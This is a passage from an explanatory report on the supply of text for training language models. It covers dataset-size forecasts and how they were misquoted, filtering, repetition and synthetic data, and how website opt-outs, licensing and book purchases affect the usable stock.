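The date is far more sensitive to how fast datasets grow. If they grew by 50% a year instead of 140%, going from 15 trillion to 300 trillion tokens would take 7.4 years instead of 3.4. If they stopped growing, no dataset would ever reach the size of the stock. An oil field still empties when production stops growing, because each year's production removes more oil, but a developer can train a new model on the same 15 trillion tokens every year without using any up.

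Developers can also share text, because training on it does not use it up. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a language model of that name, states that about 70% of the model's training data came from a collection released by the chip company NVIDIA.

### Did the dates come true?

The 2022 forecast was accurate about dataset size. The estimated stock of high-quality text was about 11 trillion tokens. In March 2024 the software company Databricks released a model trained on 12 trillion, and Meta followed with 15 trillion in April, just before the forecast's median date of mid-2024. Developers then built larger datasets. Similarly, the world used up the oil reserves listed in *The Limits to Growth* roughly on schedule and continued to produce oil.

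The 2024 forecast is harder to check because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not normally publish the size of their datasets, though developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, often do. The figures below come from Epoch AI, *Synthetic pretraining tracker* (which collects developers' own statements), ForkLog (a technology news site) and *Motif 3*.

| Model | Release | Training tokens (trillions) | Share of a 300-trillion effective stock |
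|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 15 | 5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | September 2024 | 18 | 6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 40 | 13% |
| Qwen3 235B | April 2025 | 36 | 12% |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 28.5 | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 | April 2026 | More than 32 | 11% |
| Motif 3 | August 2026 | 12.5 | 4% |

Disclosed datasets grew slightly faster than the trend for a year and then stopped growing. Had they followed the trend of 2.4 times a year, the largest would have had about 134 trillion tokens by October 2026, more than three times the largest in the table. If growth resumed at that rate in October 2026 from 40 trillion tokens, a dataset would match the 300-trillion-token stock in early 2029. The forecasts that assumed heavy overtraining have been less accurate, at least on the public evidence. Developers did overtrain, but mostly by training small models on the same text as large ones.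 Alibaba trained a version of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters on 36 trillion tokens, 3,000 times the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters.

An unpublished dataset could be much larger. Epoch AI's table lists 150 trillion tokens for gpt-oss-120b, a model OpenAI released in August 2025, which would be half the effective stock. But OpenAI has not published that number, which seems to be an estimate inferred from the computing power used, and some of that power may have been used for later stages of training.

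The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026 was for xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundredth of the amount at which the text would run short. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of that size would need about 41 trillion tokens, close to the largest disclosed dataset. Epoch AI estimates that computing power grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, counting from Grok 4's release in July 2025, a run 100 times as large would come in about May 2028. The original median is therefore still plausible if developers resume expanding their datasets as their computing power grows.

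No newer estimate of the stock has replaced the 2024 one. In May 2026, Epoch AI's website still gave Villalobos and colleagues' estimate of 300 trillion tokens and their 2026–2032 interval for running out.

### What the disclosed figures count

The disclosed numbers, like tonnes of phosphate ore and concentrate, are not fully comparable. Models split text into tokens differently. *Motif 3* estimates that its 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion if the text were split using other developers' methods. Epoch AI's table also seems to mix words and tokens. It lists 9 trillion for the Databricks model, which is 12 trillion tokens converted at 0.75 words per token, but 16 trillion for Llama 3.1, which is close to the 15.6 trillion tokens its developer reported. Confusing the two units would move the projected date by only about four months.

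Dataset sizes can also be confusing because sources count repeated text differently. Our World in Data (2026), which publishes Epoch AI's figures, defines dataset size as the number of distinct data points, so a text counts once however often a model trains on it. Developers usually report the total number of tokens the model processed, including repeats. OLMo 2 32B, for example, processed up to 6 trillion tokens in one and a half passes through its data, so its dataset had about 4 trillion distinct tokens. The larger number is the right one to compare with the effective stock, which already allows for repetition.

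Some of the tokens aren't human-written text. Llama 4's data included images and video. More than 8 trillion of the 17 trillion tokens used to train Trinity Large, a model from the American company Arcee, were synthetic, meaning other AI models had generated them. The shares in the table are therefore high estimates of how much of the stock of human-written text each developer used.

### Claims of "peak data"

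In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told an AI conference that the field had reached "peak data". He argued that computing power was still growing but data was not, because there is only one internet. A few weeks later Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, claimed that developers had "exhausted basically the cumulative sum of human knowledge" in AI training. According to TRT World, he said this had happened the previous year.

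Sutskever's point about growth has some support. Villalobos and colleagues noted that the size of Google's index had fluctuated over the previous decade with no clear upward trend. They suggested that old pages might be disappearing about as fast as new ones appear, or that Google might be limiting the index to save money. Even if the stock of text isn't growing, it can still be much larger than any training dataset.

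Musk's claim is too strong if he meant all public text. At the end of 2024 the largest disclosed dataset had 18 trillion tokens, about 6% of the effective stock, so xAI or a competitor would have needed a secret dataset about 17 times as large. He could have meant that developers had already used the best books, papers and websites, which is more plausible because datasets had passed the 2022 estimate of high-quality text in spring 2024.

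AI models have kept improving rapidly since these statements, but they could have done so even if text was scarce, because developers can train larger models on the same data. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that, with the dataset fixed at 300 trillion tokens, using larger models could improve performance by as much as a 100-fold increase in computing power would with unlimited text. Getting the full improvement would require 100 to 1,000 times more computing power, and progress would continue for another three to six years, slowing each year. Better training methods also help. The researchers cited an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance was falling by about 60% a year, and they expected developers to overcome a shortage of public text with such methods and new kinds of data.

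The levelling-off in disclosed datasets doesn't prove that text is scarce either, because developers may have found better uses for their computing power. Spending on data would be a more useful sign, much as Adelman looked to development costs for evidence of scarce oil. In 2024 Epoch AI observed that leading laboratories spent far more on computing power than on data, and expected this to reverse if data became the bottleneck.

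### How an interval became a single year

News reports and later papers have often given only the first year of the 2024 forecast's range. O'Brien's article gave the full range of 2026 to 2032, but the broadcaster PBS published it under a headline that said text could run out "as early as 2026". The Star published the same article as *AI ‘gold rush’ for chatbot training data could run out* (2024), with no year in the headline. TRT World's report on Musk's claim cited an expert at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, who linked the claim to a paper suggesting that public data could run out by 2026.

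Researchers have made the same mistake. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2024 paper as estimating a match in 2026, to support its statement that natural sources of data "are being exhausted". Its experiments on training with limited data don't depend on that date, but readers could easily take 2026 for the 2024 paper's central estimate.

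An 80% interval normally leaves a 10% chance on either side, so under the forecast, the chance that a dataset would match the stock before 2026 was roughly 10%. Quoting only 2026 is like treating a field's cautious 1P estimate as the most likely outcome.

The 2022 forecast had a similar problem. *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* (Quach, 2024) describes headlines from April 2024 saying AI models could run out of new text by the end of that year. The headlines were based on Epoch AI projections in a Stanford University report, but the study's leader told Quach he didn't expect companies to feel much of a shortage until at least the end of the decade.

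Quoting only one end of an interval can also hide how far a forecast has moved. O'Brien described the 2022 paper as forecasting a 2026 cutoff for high-quality text, which was the end of its interval, while the PBS headline used 2026 because it was the start of the new interval. Anyone comparing the two would think the forecast had barely changed, although its median was now about four years later.

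## How have filtering, repetition and generated text changed the usable stock?

Better filtering has roughly quadrupled the distinct English text developers can get from the main public web archive, compared with two popular earlier datasets. Training on the same text about four times can be nearly as good as having four times as much text, if the model isn't too large for its dataset. Researchers have reported bigger gains from other methods, but mostly in experiments with less than a thousandth of the text commercial models use.

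Filtering, repetition and generated text increase the usable stock without anyone having to write more, much as steam injection at the Kern River oil field raised the recovery factor and produced more from existing oil. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of the effective stock already allowed for filtering and repetition.

### From web page to training text

Most open training datasets start with Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that regularly copies a large sample of the web and publishes the results as snapshots. A snapshot contains each page's underlying code (HTML), in which menus and adverts surround the text. Developers turn it into training data in three main steps:

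1. An extraction program separates the main text from the rest of the page.
2. A deduplication program removes copies. It finds near-copies by reducing each page to a short fingerprint of the phrases in it and comparing the fingerprints.
3. A small model scores each page for quality, and developers keep the pages above a chosen threshold.

To build the scoring models for *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) had two large language models rate 460,000 pages for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5. They then trained much smaller models to predict the ratings, because running a large model on every page would cost too much.

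*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) showed that models trained only on filtered and deduplicated web text could match OpenAI's GPT-3 series. The dataset left out the books, papers and other curated sources that developers used to mix with web pages, and which many considered essential for a good model. In small-scale tests on models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, trained on 27 billion and 60 billion tokens, both filtering and deduplication significantly improved the results.

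This removed the limit that curated sources had placed on Epoch AI's 2022 estimate. The approach also worked in much larger training runs. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) describes a training dataset of 3.5 trillion tokens, 84% from the web and 16% from curated sources, so the Falcon models don't prove that web text alone is enough at that scale.

### How much text is in one archive?

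Estimates of the usable stock can vary by a factor of 75, depending on how text is filtered and whether near-copies are removed. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. Keeping only educational pages reduced this to 1.3 trillion. Su and colleagues estimated that 0.2 trillion of these would remain after removing near-copies across the entire dataset.

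Duplicates also make it harder to distinguish new text from repeated text. DCLM, another filtered web dataset, has 3.8 trillion tokens, of which about 1 trillion are distinct. Training on it once is in effect training on the distinct text almost four times.

Su and colleagues at NVIDIA thought that existing filters threw away too much. On 13 snapshots, one extraction program followed by the usual rule-based filters left 994 billion tokens, of which 80 billion scored as high quality. Switching the extraction program to jusText raised the total to 1,380 billion and the high-quality part to 104 billion. Also dropping the rule-based filters raised them to 1,804 billion and 127 billion. Together, the two changes yielded 81% more text and 57% more high-quality text from the same pages.

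They also combined three scoring models and used the highest score for each page, because each model gave low scores to some good pages that another scored highly. From 99 snapshots they obtained 4.4 trillion distinct tokens, about four times as many as in DCLM or a looser version of the educational FineWeb dataset. Only about 1.1 trillion of these tokens were in the top two of their five quality levels, so much of the increase came from keeping average pages.

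The average pages in Nemotron-CC don't seem to have done much harm. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens scored 53.0 on MMLU (a multiple-choice test across many academic subjects) when most of its text came from Nemotron-CC and 53.4 when it came from DCLM. That run was too short to need Nemotron-CC's extra text. In a run of 15 trillion tokens, 7.2 trillion of them from Nemotron-CC, the model scored 70.3, compared with 65.3 for Meta's Llama 3.1 model of the same size. Averaged over ten tests, its lead was only half a point. The rest of the two models' training data also differed, so the lead can't all be attributed to filtering.

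Loosening a filter too far reduces quality. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) kept different shares of the highest-scoring pages from the same crawl and trained 7-billion-parameter models on 276 billion tokens from each filtered set.

| Extraction programs | Pages kept | Tokens (billion) | CORE score | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| resiliparse | Top 11% | 386 | 47.4 | 52.9 |
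| resiliparse | Top 15% | 540 | 47.6 | 51.7 |
| resiliparse | Top 18% | 650 | 47.1 | 47.4 |
| resiliparse, trafilatura and jusText | Top 11% to 15% | 662 | 47.6 | 50.8 |

Relaxing the filter to keep the top 18% of pages instead of the top 11% produced 68% more text but lowered the MMLU score by more than five points. Combining the pages that survived filtering with any of three extraction programs produced slightly more text than that and lowered the score by only two points. This worked because different pages survived with each program, and 61% of all surviving pages did so with only one. After another round of deduplication, the combined dataset was still up to 58% larger than the original.

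The extraction program also affects what a model can learn from a page. Li and colleagues trained models partly on pages containing tables and tested them on questions about tables. The models scored 11.9% when the text was extracted with resiliparse and 1.6% when it was extracted with jusText, which usually deletes tables. *Dripper* (2025) reports a similar benefit from using a small language model to pick out the main text, based on a comparison of two datasets of about 63 billion tokens that were cleaned in the same way after extraction.

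Web archives also contain files that developers had mostly ignored. Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025) reports that the FineWeb team had "effectively exhausted" Common Crawl's HTML archives and then recovered about 3 trillion tokens from 475 million PDFs in the same archives. PDFs are harder to process than web pages. According to *EngGPT2* (2026), a technical report on a language model trained partly on the resulting dataset, one program extracts embedded text, while text-recognition software handles pages that are only images.

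More PDF text may be recoverable, because Common Crawl cuts off files above a size limit. *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text* (2026) found that the limit affected 23% of PDF documents but removed 63% of the tokens, because the longest documents lost the most text. Hugging Face recovered about half of its truncated files by downloading them again. Common Crawl has since raised the limit, but about 30% of the text is still at risk of being cut off.

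Epoch AI's middle values imply about 100 trillion tokens of usable web text before any repetition. Two open datasets, FinePDFs and the distinct English text in Nemotron-CC, together contain less than a tenth of that. In oil terms, much of the estimated stock is still closer to a resource than to reserves.

### What is repeated text worth?

In 2023, developers usually trained large language models on each text only once. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) found in controlled experiments that training for up to about four epochs was nearly as good as training on the same number of new tokens. After that, each further repetition helped less. They also found that adding computer code could stretch a limited supply of text by another factor of two.

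They described the declining benefit with a formula. If U is the number of distinct tokens and E is the number of extra epochs after the first, then:

effective tokens = U × (1 + r × (1 − e^(−E/r)))

The constant r controls how quickly repeated text loses its value. If r is 15 and a developer has 1 trillion distinct tokens, four epochs (the first pass plus three repetitions) are worth 3.7 trillion tokens. Sixteen epochs are worth 10.5 trillion, and no amount of repetition can bring the total above 16 trillion.

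In practice, too much repetition makes a model worse. It starts to overfit, memorising details of its training text that don't help it predict other text. Its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts unfamiliar text, then begins to rise. The 2023 formula can't represent this rise. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that Muennighoff's team acknowledged the problem and excluded most of the overfitted runs from the data they used to fit the formula.

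Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added a penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form, the penalty is:

extra loss = P × extra epochs × parameters ÷ distinct tokens

P is a constant estimated from the experiments. According to this formula, doubling the size of the model does as much harm as doubling the number of extra epochs. The researchers tested a fuller version by training the models it selected. For 500 million distinct tokens, it selected a model with 2.2 billion parameters trained for three epochs, while Muennighoff's formula selected one with 950 million parameters trained for seven. With the same computing budget, the larger model predicted text considerably better.

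So four epochs is not a universal limit. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition by finding how much new text would have given the same result:

value of a repeated token = (equivalent new tokens − distinct tokens) ÷ repeated tokens

In one set of experiments, models of different sizes were trained on the same 1 billion tokens. Over four epochs, each repeated token was worth 0.81 of a new one for a model with 59 million parameters, but only 0.59 for a model with 1 billion. The whole run was therefore worth 3.4 billion new tokens for the small model (1 + 0.81 × 3) and 2.8 billion for the large one. Loss was lowest after about 15 epochs for a model with 127 million parameters, but after four for one with 2 billion.

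Larger models did worse with repeated text because they had less distinct text per parameter. When Chai and Xiong increased the text in proportion to the model, the best number of epochs hardly changed. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) also reports that, in 100-epoch training runs on 0.2 billion to 2 billion tokens, larger datasets could be repeated more, although the effect eventually levelled off.

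Chai and Xiong also calculated the number of epochs at which repeated tokens are worth, on average, half as much as new ones. It was four or five at up to 20 training tokens per parameter and about ten at 300. Five epochs would then be worth three times the distinct text (1 + 0.5 × 4), and ten would be worth 5.5 times. These multiples are close to Epoch AI's assumption that repetition multiplies the stock by two to five.

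The match is encouraging for heavily overtrained models such as Llama 3, but the largest model in that part of the study had only 361 million parameters. Repeating one part of the dataset several times before moving to the next gave much worse results than repeating the whole dataset.

### Regularisation and ensembles

Regularisation is any technique that discourages overfitting. The most common one for language models is weight decay, in which the training program shrinks the parameters slightly towards zero at every step. A parameter stays large only if training on the text keeps increasing it, which makes it harder for the model to memorise accidental details.

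An ensemble is a group of models trained separately and combined by averaging their predictions. Each model starts from different random values and trains on the text in a different order, so the models make somewhat different mistakes, and averaging cancels out some of those mistakes.

Kim and colleagues tested regularisation and ensembles on 200 million tokens, treating computing power as unlimited. Their baseline was the best model they could get by adjusting its size and the number of epochs, so it already included repetition. The best weight decay for their largest models was about 30 times the usual setting. They estimated that the baseline would need 5.17 times as much text, or just over 1 billion tokens, to match the two techniques combined.

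The 5.17-fold gain is an extrapolation. The researchers measured how the loss fell as they added more and larger models to the ensemble, then projected that trend to infinitely many models of infinite size. The best ensemble they trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, was equivalent to having 3.75 times as much text. A single regularised model of that size was equivalent to having 2.09 times as much.

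Running several models for every user would take a lot of computation, so Kim's team also trained one small model on a mixture of the original text and text generated by an ensemble of eight. This technique, called distillation, kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage over a single model and needed an eighth of the computation to run.

In a more practical test, the researchers gave an existing model with 3 billion parameters extra training on mathematical web pages. An ensemble trained on 4 billion of the tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained on all 73 billion. Some of that advantage came from better training settings, which the single model didn't have.

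Kim and colleagues repeated their main experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens and estimated a gain of about five times at each size. The 2026 studies support the techniques but don't extend them to much larger datasets:

- Baron and colleagues trained on 100 million tokens. With older settings, the lowest loss came at 10¹⁹ FLOP, and using more computing power made the results worse. With weight decay adjusted to each run and ensembles added, the results kept improving up to 10²⁰ FLOP, 12 times the computing power used to fit their formulas. They expect similar gains on larger datasets.
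- Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, added a form of regularisation that hides random tokens from the model during training. On top of strong weight decay, it was worth about 1.3 times as much text, at 200 million to 400 million tokens.
- Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, claimed a gain of 12.9 times for a model with 1.8 billion parameters and 100 million tokens. An ordinary ensemble already achieved about 10 times by the same measure, so their new method added about 30%. They used a different baseline from Kim's, so the 12.9 and 5.17 aren't comparable.

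Lovelace's team used more text, up to 6 billion distinct tokens, and found that strong weight decay reduced the overfitting penalty by about 70%. They did not test ensembles.

### Rewritten pages and new problems

Language models can generate training text by rewriting existing pages or by producing new material, such as mathematics problems and computer programs, whose answers another program can check.

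Su and colleagues used a language model with 12 billion parameters to rewrite web pages. It turned 403 billion tokens of low-quality text into 336 billion tokens in the style of Wikipedia, mainly to remove errors and clutter. It also rewrote 451 billion tokens of high-quality text in five ways, including question-and-answer pairs, short summaries and lists of facts. This produced about 1.5 trillion tokens, more than three times the original amount.

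A model rewriting a page adds few facts, if any, because it is instructed to work from that page. The result is closer to repetition than to new writing, so counting rewritten tokens as new text would exaggerate the stock, although they may be more useful than exact copies.

An 8-billion-parameter model scored 59.0 on MMLU when trained on a selection of Nemotron-CC's best pages, about half of it rewritten as questions and answers, compared with 53.4 when trained on DCLM. Su and colleagues attributed some of their gains to rewriting, but the two datasets in this comparison also contained different pages.

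Generated solutions to new problems can add information that wasn't in the original text. If a model attempts a mathematics problem many times and a checker rejects the wrong answers, the remaining solutions may include some that nobody has written down. The added information is which attempts were right, and it comes from the checker. The method only works where checking is reliable, as in mathematics and programming, and can't supply more history or journalism.

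*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that, for the same number of training steps, many passes through a small set of worked solutions improved reasoning more than one pass through a larger set. The paper studied fine-tuning, a short stage of extra training that adapts an existing model. Because that model has already learned from a huge amount of text, the result is weak evidence of how often developers can repeat the main dataset.

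Some researchers have tried artificial data that isn't language, such as nested brackets or patterns that develop on a grid according to fixed rules, because a computer can generate unlimited amounts of it. In *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) trained models on such data before training them on ordinary text. With the same total computing power, these models never predicted ordinary text better than models trained on it from the start, even when the researchers had only 100 million tokens of text and had to repeat them.

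When Stern and colleagues added the artificial data without reducing the training on ordinary text, it helped only with small datasets, and the benefit had disappeared by 1 billion tokens. They also reproduced a 5.4% improvement from an earlier study, then found that the difference disappeared when they chose better starting values for the model. Their results are evidence against using such data as a separate first stage, but they don't rule out mixing it in throughout training.

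### Can a model learn from its own output?

Repeatedly training models on text from earlier models can make them worse, a problem known as model collapse. This happens partly because rare material gets lost. Suppose one document in a million mentions a particular fact, and a model that has learned these proportions perfectly generates a million new documents. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact. In that case, a model trained only on those documents can't learn the fact, and neither can any model trained only on its output.

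Keeping the original text in the training data prevents this kind of loss. Kim and colleagues mixed real text with text generated by a 300-million-parameter model, then trained a new model of the same size on the mixture. The new model performed much better than the one that had generated the text, the opposite of what the papers they cited on model collapse had found. It did about as well as they predicted for an infinitely large regularised model. They tested only one round of generation and retraining, with 200 million tokens of real text.

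Mandal and colleagues trained successive versions of a model over dozens of rounds, each partly to match the previous version's predictions. The results improved instead of collapsing. But the earlier version gave its probabilities for every possible next token in the real text rather than generating documents, so rare facts stayed in the dataset and the new version received more information than the text alone provides.

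These experiments suggest that generated text is safest as an addition to real text. They don't show how much a developer can add, or what happens when unlabelled web pages written by many different models enter the training data.

### Which gains have developers achieved at production scale?

The evidence is strongest for filtering and for using generated text alongside real text, because developers have used both in training runs of trillions of tokens. The evidence for very heavy repetition, strong weight decay and ensembles comes from far smaller datasets.

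| Method | Scale of the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training mostly on filtered web text | 3.5 trillion tokens (*The Falcon Series of Open Language Models*) | Used for a full series of models |
| Looser filtering plus rewriting | 15 trillion tokens, 8 billion parameters (Su and colleagues) | Slightly better on average than Llama 3.1 8B |
| Combining three extraction programs | 276 billion tokens, 7 billion parameters (Li and colleagues) | Up to 58% more text after deduplication |
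| Four epochs on a fixed dataset | 1 billion distinct tokens, up to 1 billion parameters (Chai and Xiong) | Repeated tokens worth 0.59 to 0.81 of new ones |
| Regularisation and ensembles | 200 million distinct tokens, five models of 1.4 billion parameters (Kim and colleagues) | 3.75 times as much text achieved, 5.17 times extrapolated |

If the 5.17-fold gain held for commercial models, it would delay Epoch AI's projected date by about 1.9 years at the historical growth rate of datasets (log₁₀(5.17) ÷ 0.38). That is a big assumption, because Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than 9,000 times the size of the largest dataset in Kim's main experiments.

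The models were also unusually large for their datasets. Kim's 1.4-billion-parameter models had seven parameters for every distinct token, while the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 had 214 tokens for every parameter. Models with that much text per parameter overfit less, so regularisation probably helps them less.

A developer could use Kim's ratio of parameters to tokens at commercial scale, but would need an enormous amount of computing power. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need 105 trillion parameters. Training it for eight epochs, as Kim's team did with their largest single model, would take about 7.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, roughly 150 times as much computing power as xAI used for Grok 4. An ensemble of five such models would take at least five times as much.

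## How do permissions and access change the usable stock?

Developers would lose about 8% of their web text if they obeyed every website's instructions to AI crawlers, according to a measurement from January 2025. They would lose roughly half if they also obeyed websites' terms of service. Even the larger loss would bring Epoch AI's projected exhaustion date forward by only about 10 months, because training datasets have grown so quickly.

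Under the SEC's rules, an oil company can count a barrel as proved only if existing regulations let it produce the oil. Epoch AI's estimate of the stock of text has no such condition. Villalobos and colleagues adjusted it for quality and repetition but didn't subtract text whose owners had refused to let AI developers use it.

### How can a public page be unavailable?

Most websites have a file called robots.txt, which lists the parts of the site that crawlers (programs that copy web pages) may visit. Owners can use it to ask particular crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, to stay away, but the file can't enforce the request. In *terms.txt*, a proposal for a stricter successor, Chowdhury (2026) points out that robots.txt also can't confirm that a crawler calling itself GPTBot is GPTBot, or allow a crawler to index a page for search but not train on it.

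Technical blocking is stronger than terms of service, because the server refuses to send the page. Terms of service can forbid AI training in ordinary language, but crawlers rarely follow them. Copyright law may forbid copying a page that anyone can read, and privacy law may restrict the use of personal data even when it is public.

A robots.txt file can have legal force in the European Union. EU law lets anyone analyse text they can lawfully access, including for commercial AI training, unless the copyright holder has opted out "by machine-readable means". Developers of general-purpose AI models must identify and respect these opt-outs.

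### Consent in Crisis

The best-known study of these restrictions is *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), from the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit AI training data. It covered about 14,000 websites that had supplied text to three open training datasets, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. One sample combined the 2,000 largest sources of text in each dataset, which came to 3,950 sites. The other consisted of 10,000 sites drawn at random from the 10 million that appear in all three datasets.

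The researchers used the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine to collect monthly copies of each site's robots.txt file and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024. They calculated the share of the tokens that came from sites that completely barred at least one AI developer or web archive.

Such sites supplied about 1% of the tokens in the three datasets in mid-2023 and 5% to 7% by April 2024. Among the largest sources, the share rose from less than 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year. News sites accounted for much of the increase.

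A site counted as restricted even if it barred only one company, so these figures overstate what any single developer lost. Among C4's largest sources, sites that barred OpenAI supplied 26% of the tokens, compared with 10% for sites that barred Google's AI crawler and 4% for those that barred Meta's. Developers therefore had different usable stocks, partly because website owners had heard of some crawlers and not others.

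Terms of service were far more restrictive. Sites supplying about half of the tokens prohibited crawling or AI use in their terms, but this estimate is rough. For RefinedWeb, it was 53%, plus or minus 30 percentage points.

### What does obeying robots.txt cost?

Longpre and colleagues forecast that robots.txt files would restrict another 2% to 4% of tokens by April 2025, bringing the total to between 7% and 11%. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) took the educational FineWeb dataset and removed every site that blocked AI crawlers in January 2025, which cut the number of tokens by 8%. This roughly supports the forecast, although the two studies used different datasets and lists of crawlers.

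They then trained one model on the full dataset and another on the reduced one. Each model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens. Their average scores on ten general tests were almost identical, at 42.5 for the full dataset and 42.8 for the reduced one. Removing 1,158 news publishers as well cut the text by another 4%, and the score was 42.6.

Part of the reason is that other sites republish the same material. Even in the reduced dataset, 0.27% of documents shared a passage of 50 consecutive words with the *New York Times*, compared with 0.35% before. But the model trained on the reduced dataset was worse at questions about facts from tables and lists, and further training showed a noticeable gap in medical knowledge. These were small models with more text available than they could use, so the experiment is weak evidence about a developer that needs every token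 it can get.

### Blocking in 2026

Relatively few ordinary websites opt out of AI training. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked 3.4 million sites in five European countries in October 2026. The share that opted out ranged from 0.7% in Germany to 3.8% in the Czech Republic. Popular sites opted out 4 to 13 times as often as the rest.

According to *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025), just under 60% of the 500 largest news sites blocked AI crawlers, compared with less than 10% of the largest retailers. Counting blocked websites can understate the loss of text, since a newspaper may publish far more text than a retailer.

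Most of the Czech opt-outs came from one company, Shoptet, which provides software for online shops. It appears to have added an opt-out to its customers' robots.txt files between August and September 2026. Customers can change the setting, but most have not. Without Shoptet's files, the Czech rate would be 0.8%, much like Germany's. Lawenda notes that it is legally unclear whether a default setting counts as the copyright holder's decision. If it doesn't, much of the Czech restriction could disappear without any owner changing their mind.

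Lawenda also found that researchers who rely on Common Crawl undercount opt-outs. Common Crawl's crawler obeys robots.txt, so sites that block it rarely appear in its archive. In a random sample of all registered Slovak domains, 4.3% of working sites opted out, compared with 2.9% of those listed by Common Crawl.

These figures exclude blocking by companies such as Cloudflare, which sits between websites and their visitors and can block crawlers. More than 20% of the web uses its network. Cloudflare (2026) announced that from 15 September it would block training crawlers by default on pages with adverts, but only for websites new to its service. It would still allow search crawlers.

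Some crawlers, including Google's, collect pages for both search and AI training, so a site that blocks Google's crawler may disappear from its search results. Lee and Becker, in *Your site, your rules*, explained that Cloudflare would apply the strictest relevant rule to such crawlers. Customers who had chosen to block training would therefore block Google's crawler too, unless they opted out of the change.

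Cloudflare also lets owners charge for access. In July 2025 it launched a private trial of Pay Per Crawl, which responds to a crawler's request for a page with a price. A year later it began experimenting with payments each time a page appears in an AI search result. Conroy's *Making AI search smarter* explains the change by calling crawling "a crude measure of value". A page might be copied once and cited thousands of times. The new payments are for search, so they may do little to increase the supply of training text.

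### Do crawlers obey?

Large developers' declared training crawlers mostly seem to obey robots.txt. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) cites an earlier study in which crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl followed it. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) reports similar efforts to comply by OpenAI's and Anthropic's crawlers, but finds that crawlers in general complied less with stricter rules.

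Undeclared crawlers are harder to study. In August 2025 Cloudflare reported that Perplexity, an AI search company, had used disguised crawlers to fetch pages from sites that had barred its declared one. Cloudflare sells protection against crawlers, so it has an interest in publicising such cases. Longpre and colleagues suspected that similar accusations in 2024 involved pages fetched to answer users' questions rather than for training.

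Even if every crawler obeyed sites' instructions, developers would still have the text they've already collected. Common Crawl checks a site's instructions when it copies a page, and its archive goes back to 2008. A newspaper that blocked crawlers in 2024 may still have years of articles in the archive. New restrictions therefore mainly reduce the supply of recent text, unless developers delete old copies, as Fan's team did.

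### Buying and opening up more text

Licences can restore access to restricted text. Reddit sold licences to Google and OpenAI in 2024, and several news publishers have made similar deals. Much of this text was already on the public web, so a licence often adds nothing to Epoch AI's estimate of the total stock. A licence can still provide newer text, a cleaner copy and protection against lawsuits.

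Printed books are a more obvious addition. TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, a July 2026 Chinese report on AI companies buying used books, reports that Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars on millions of printed books. Workers cut off the spines, scanned the pages and sent the remains for recycling. Other AI companies have been placing orders for 1,000 to 1 million used books through ISBNdb, a book database company. Books printed before 2022 are attractive partly because they contain almost no AI-generated text.

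TMTPost gives no token counts, but a rough estimate is possible. If an average book has 100,000 words, or 125,000 tokens, then:

2 million books × 125,000 = 0.25 trillion tokens

111 million books × 125,000 = about 14 trillion tokens

The first figure is the upper end of what Anthropic's suppliers proposed to scan. The second covers ISBNdb's entire catalogue, which probably includes many editions of the same book. Books are worth buying for their quality, but even all 14 trillion tokens would add only about a seventh to the usable text on the web before repetition, and would delay the projected date by less than two months.

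Transcribed speech adds up slowly too. At 150 words a minute, an hour of speech is about 11,000 tokens, so a trillion tokens would take almost 90 million hours. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that all online video, including the pictures, was equivalent to 1,350 trillion text tokens. They concluded that video and images together would not be enough to prevent a shortage. Paying people to write would be slower still. They calculated that 10 million people typing for eight hours a day could produce 70 trillion words a year, which would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

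Private writing is the largest untapped source. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that social media and messaging apps hold about 1,000 trillion tokens each. Adding their upper estimate for the public web gives the total of 3,000 trillion mentioned earlier. A stock of that size would delay the projected exhaustion date by only about 18 months.

Even this delay is probably an overestimate. Training on private messages would seriously violate privacy and probably lead to lawsuits. Social media posts are also worse training material, on average, than ordinary web pages. No single developer is likely to get all of the text, because rival companies own the platforms. A company could train on its own users' posts if the law and its terms allowed it, but this would not give its competitors any more text.

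### What have the courts decided?

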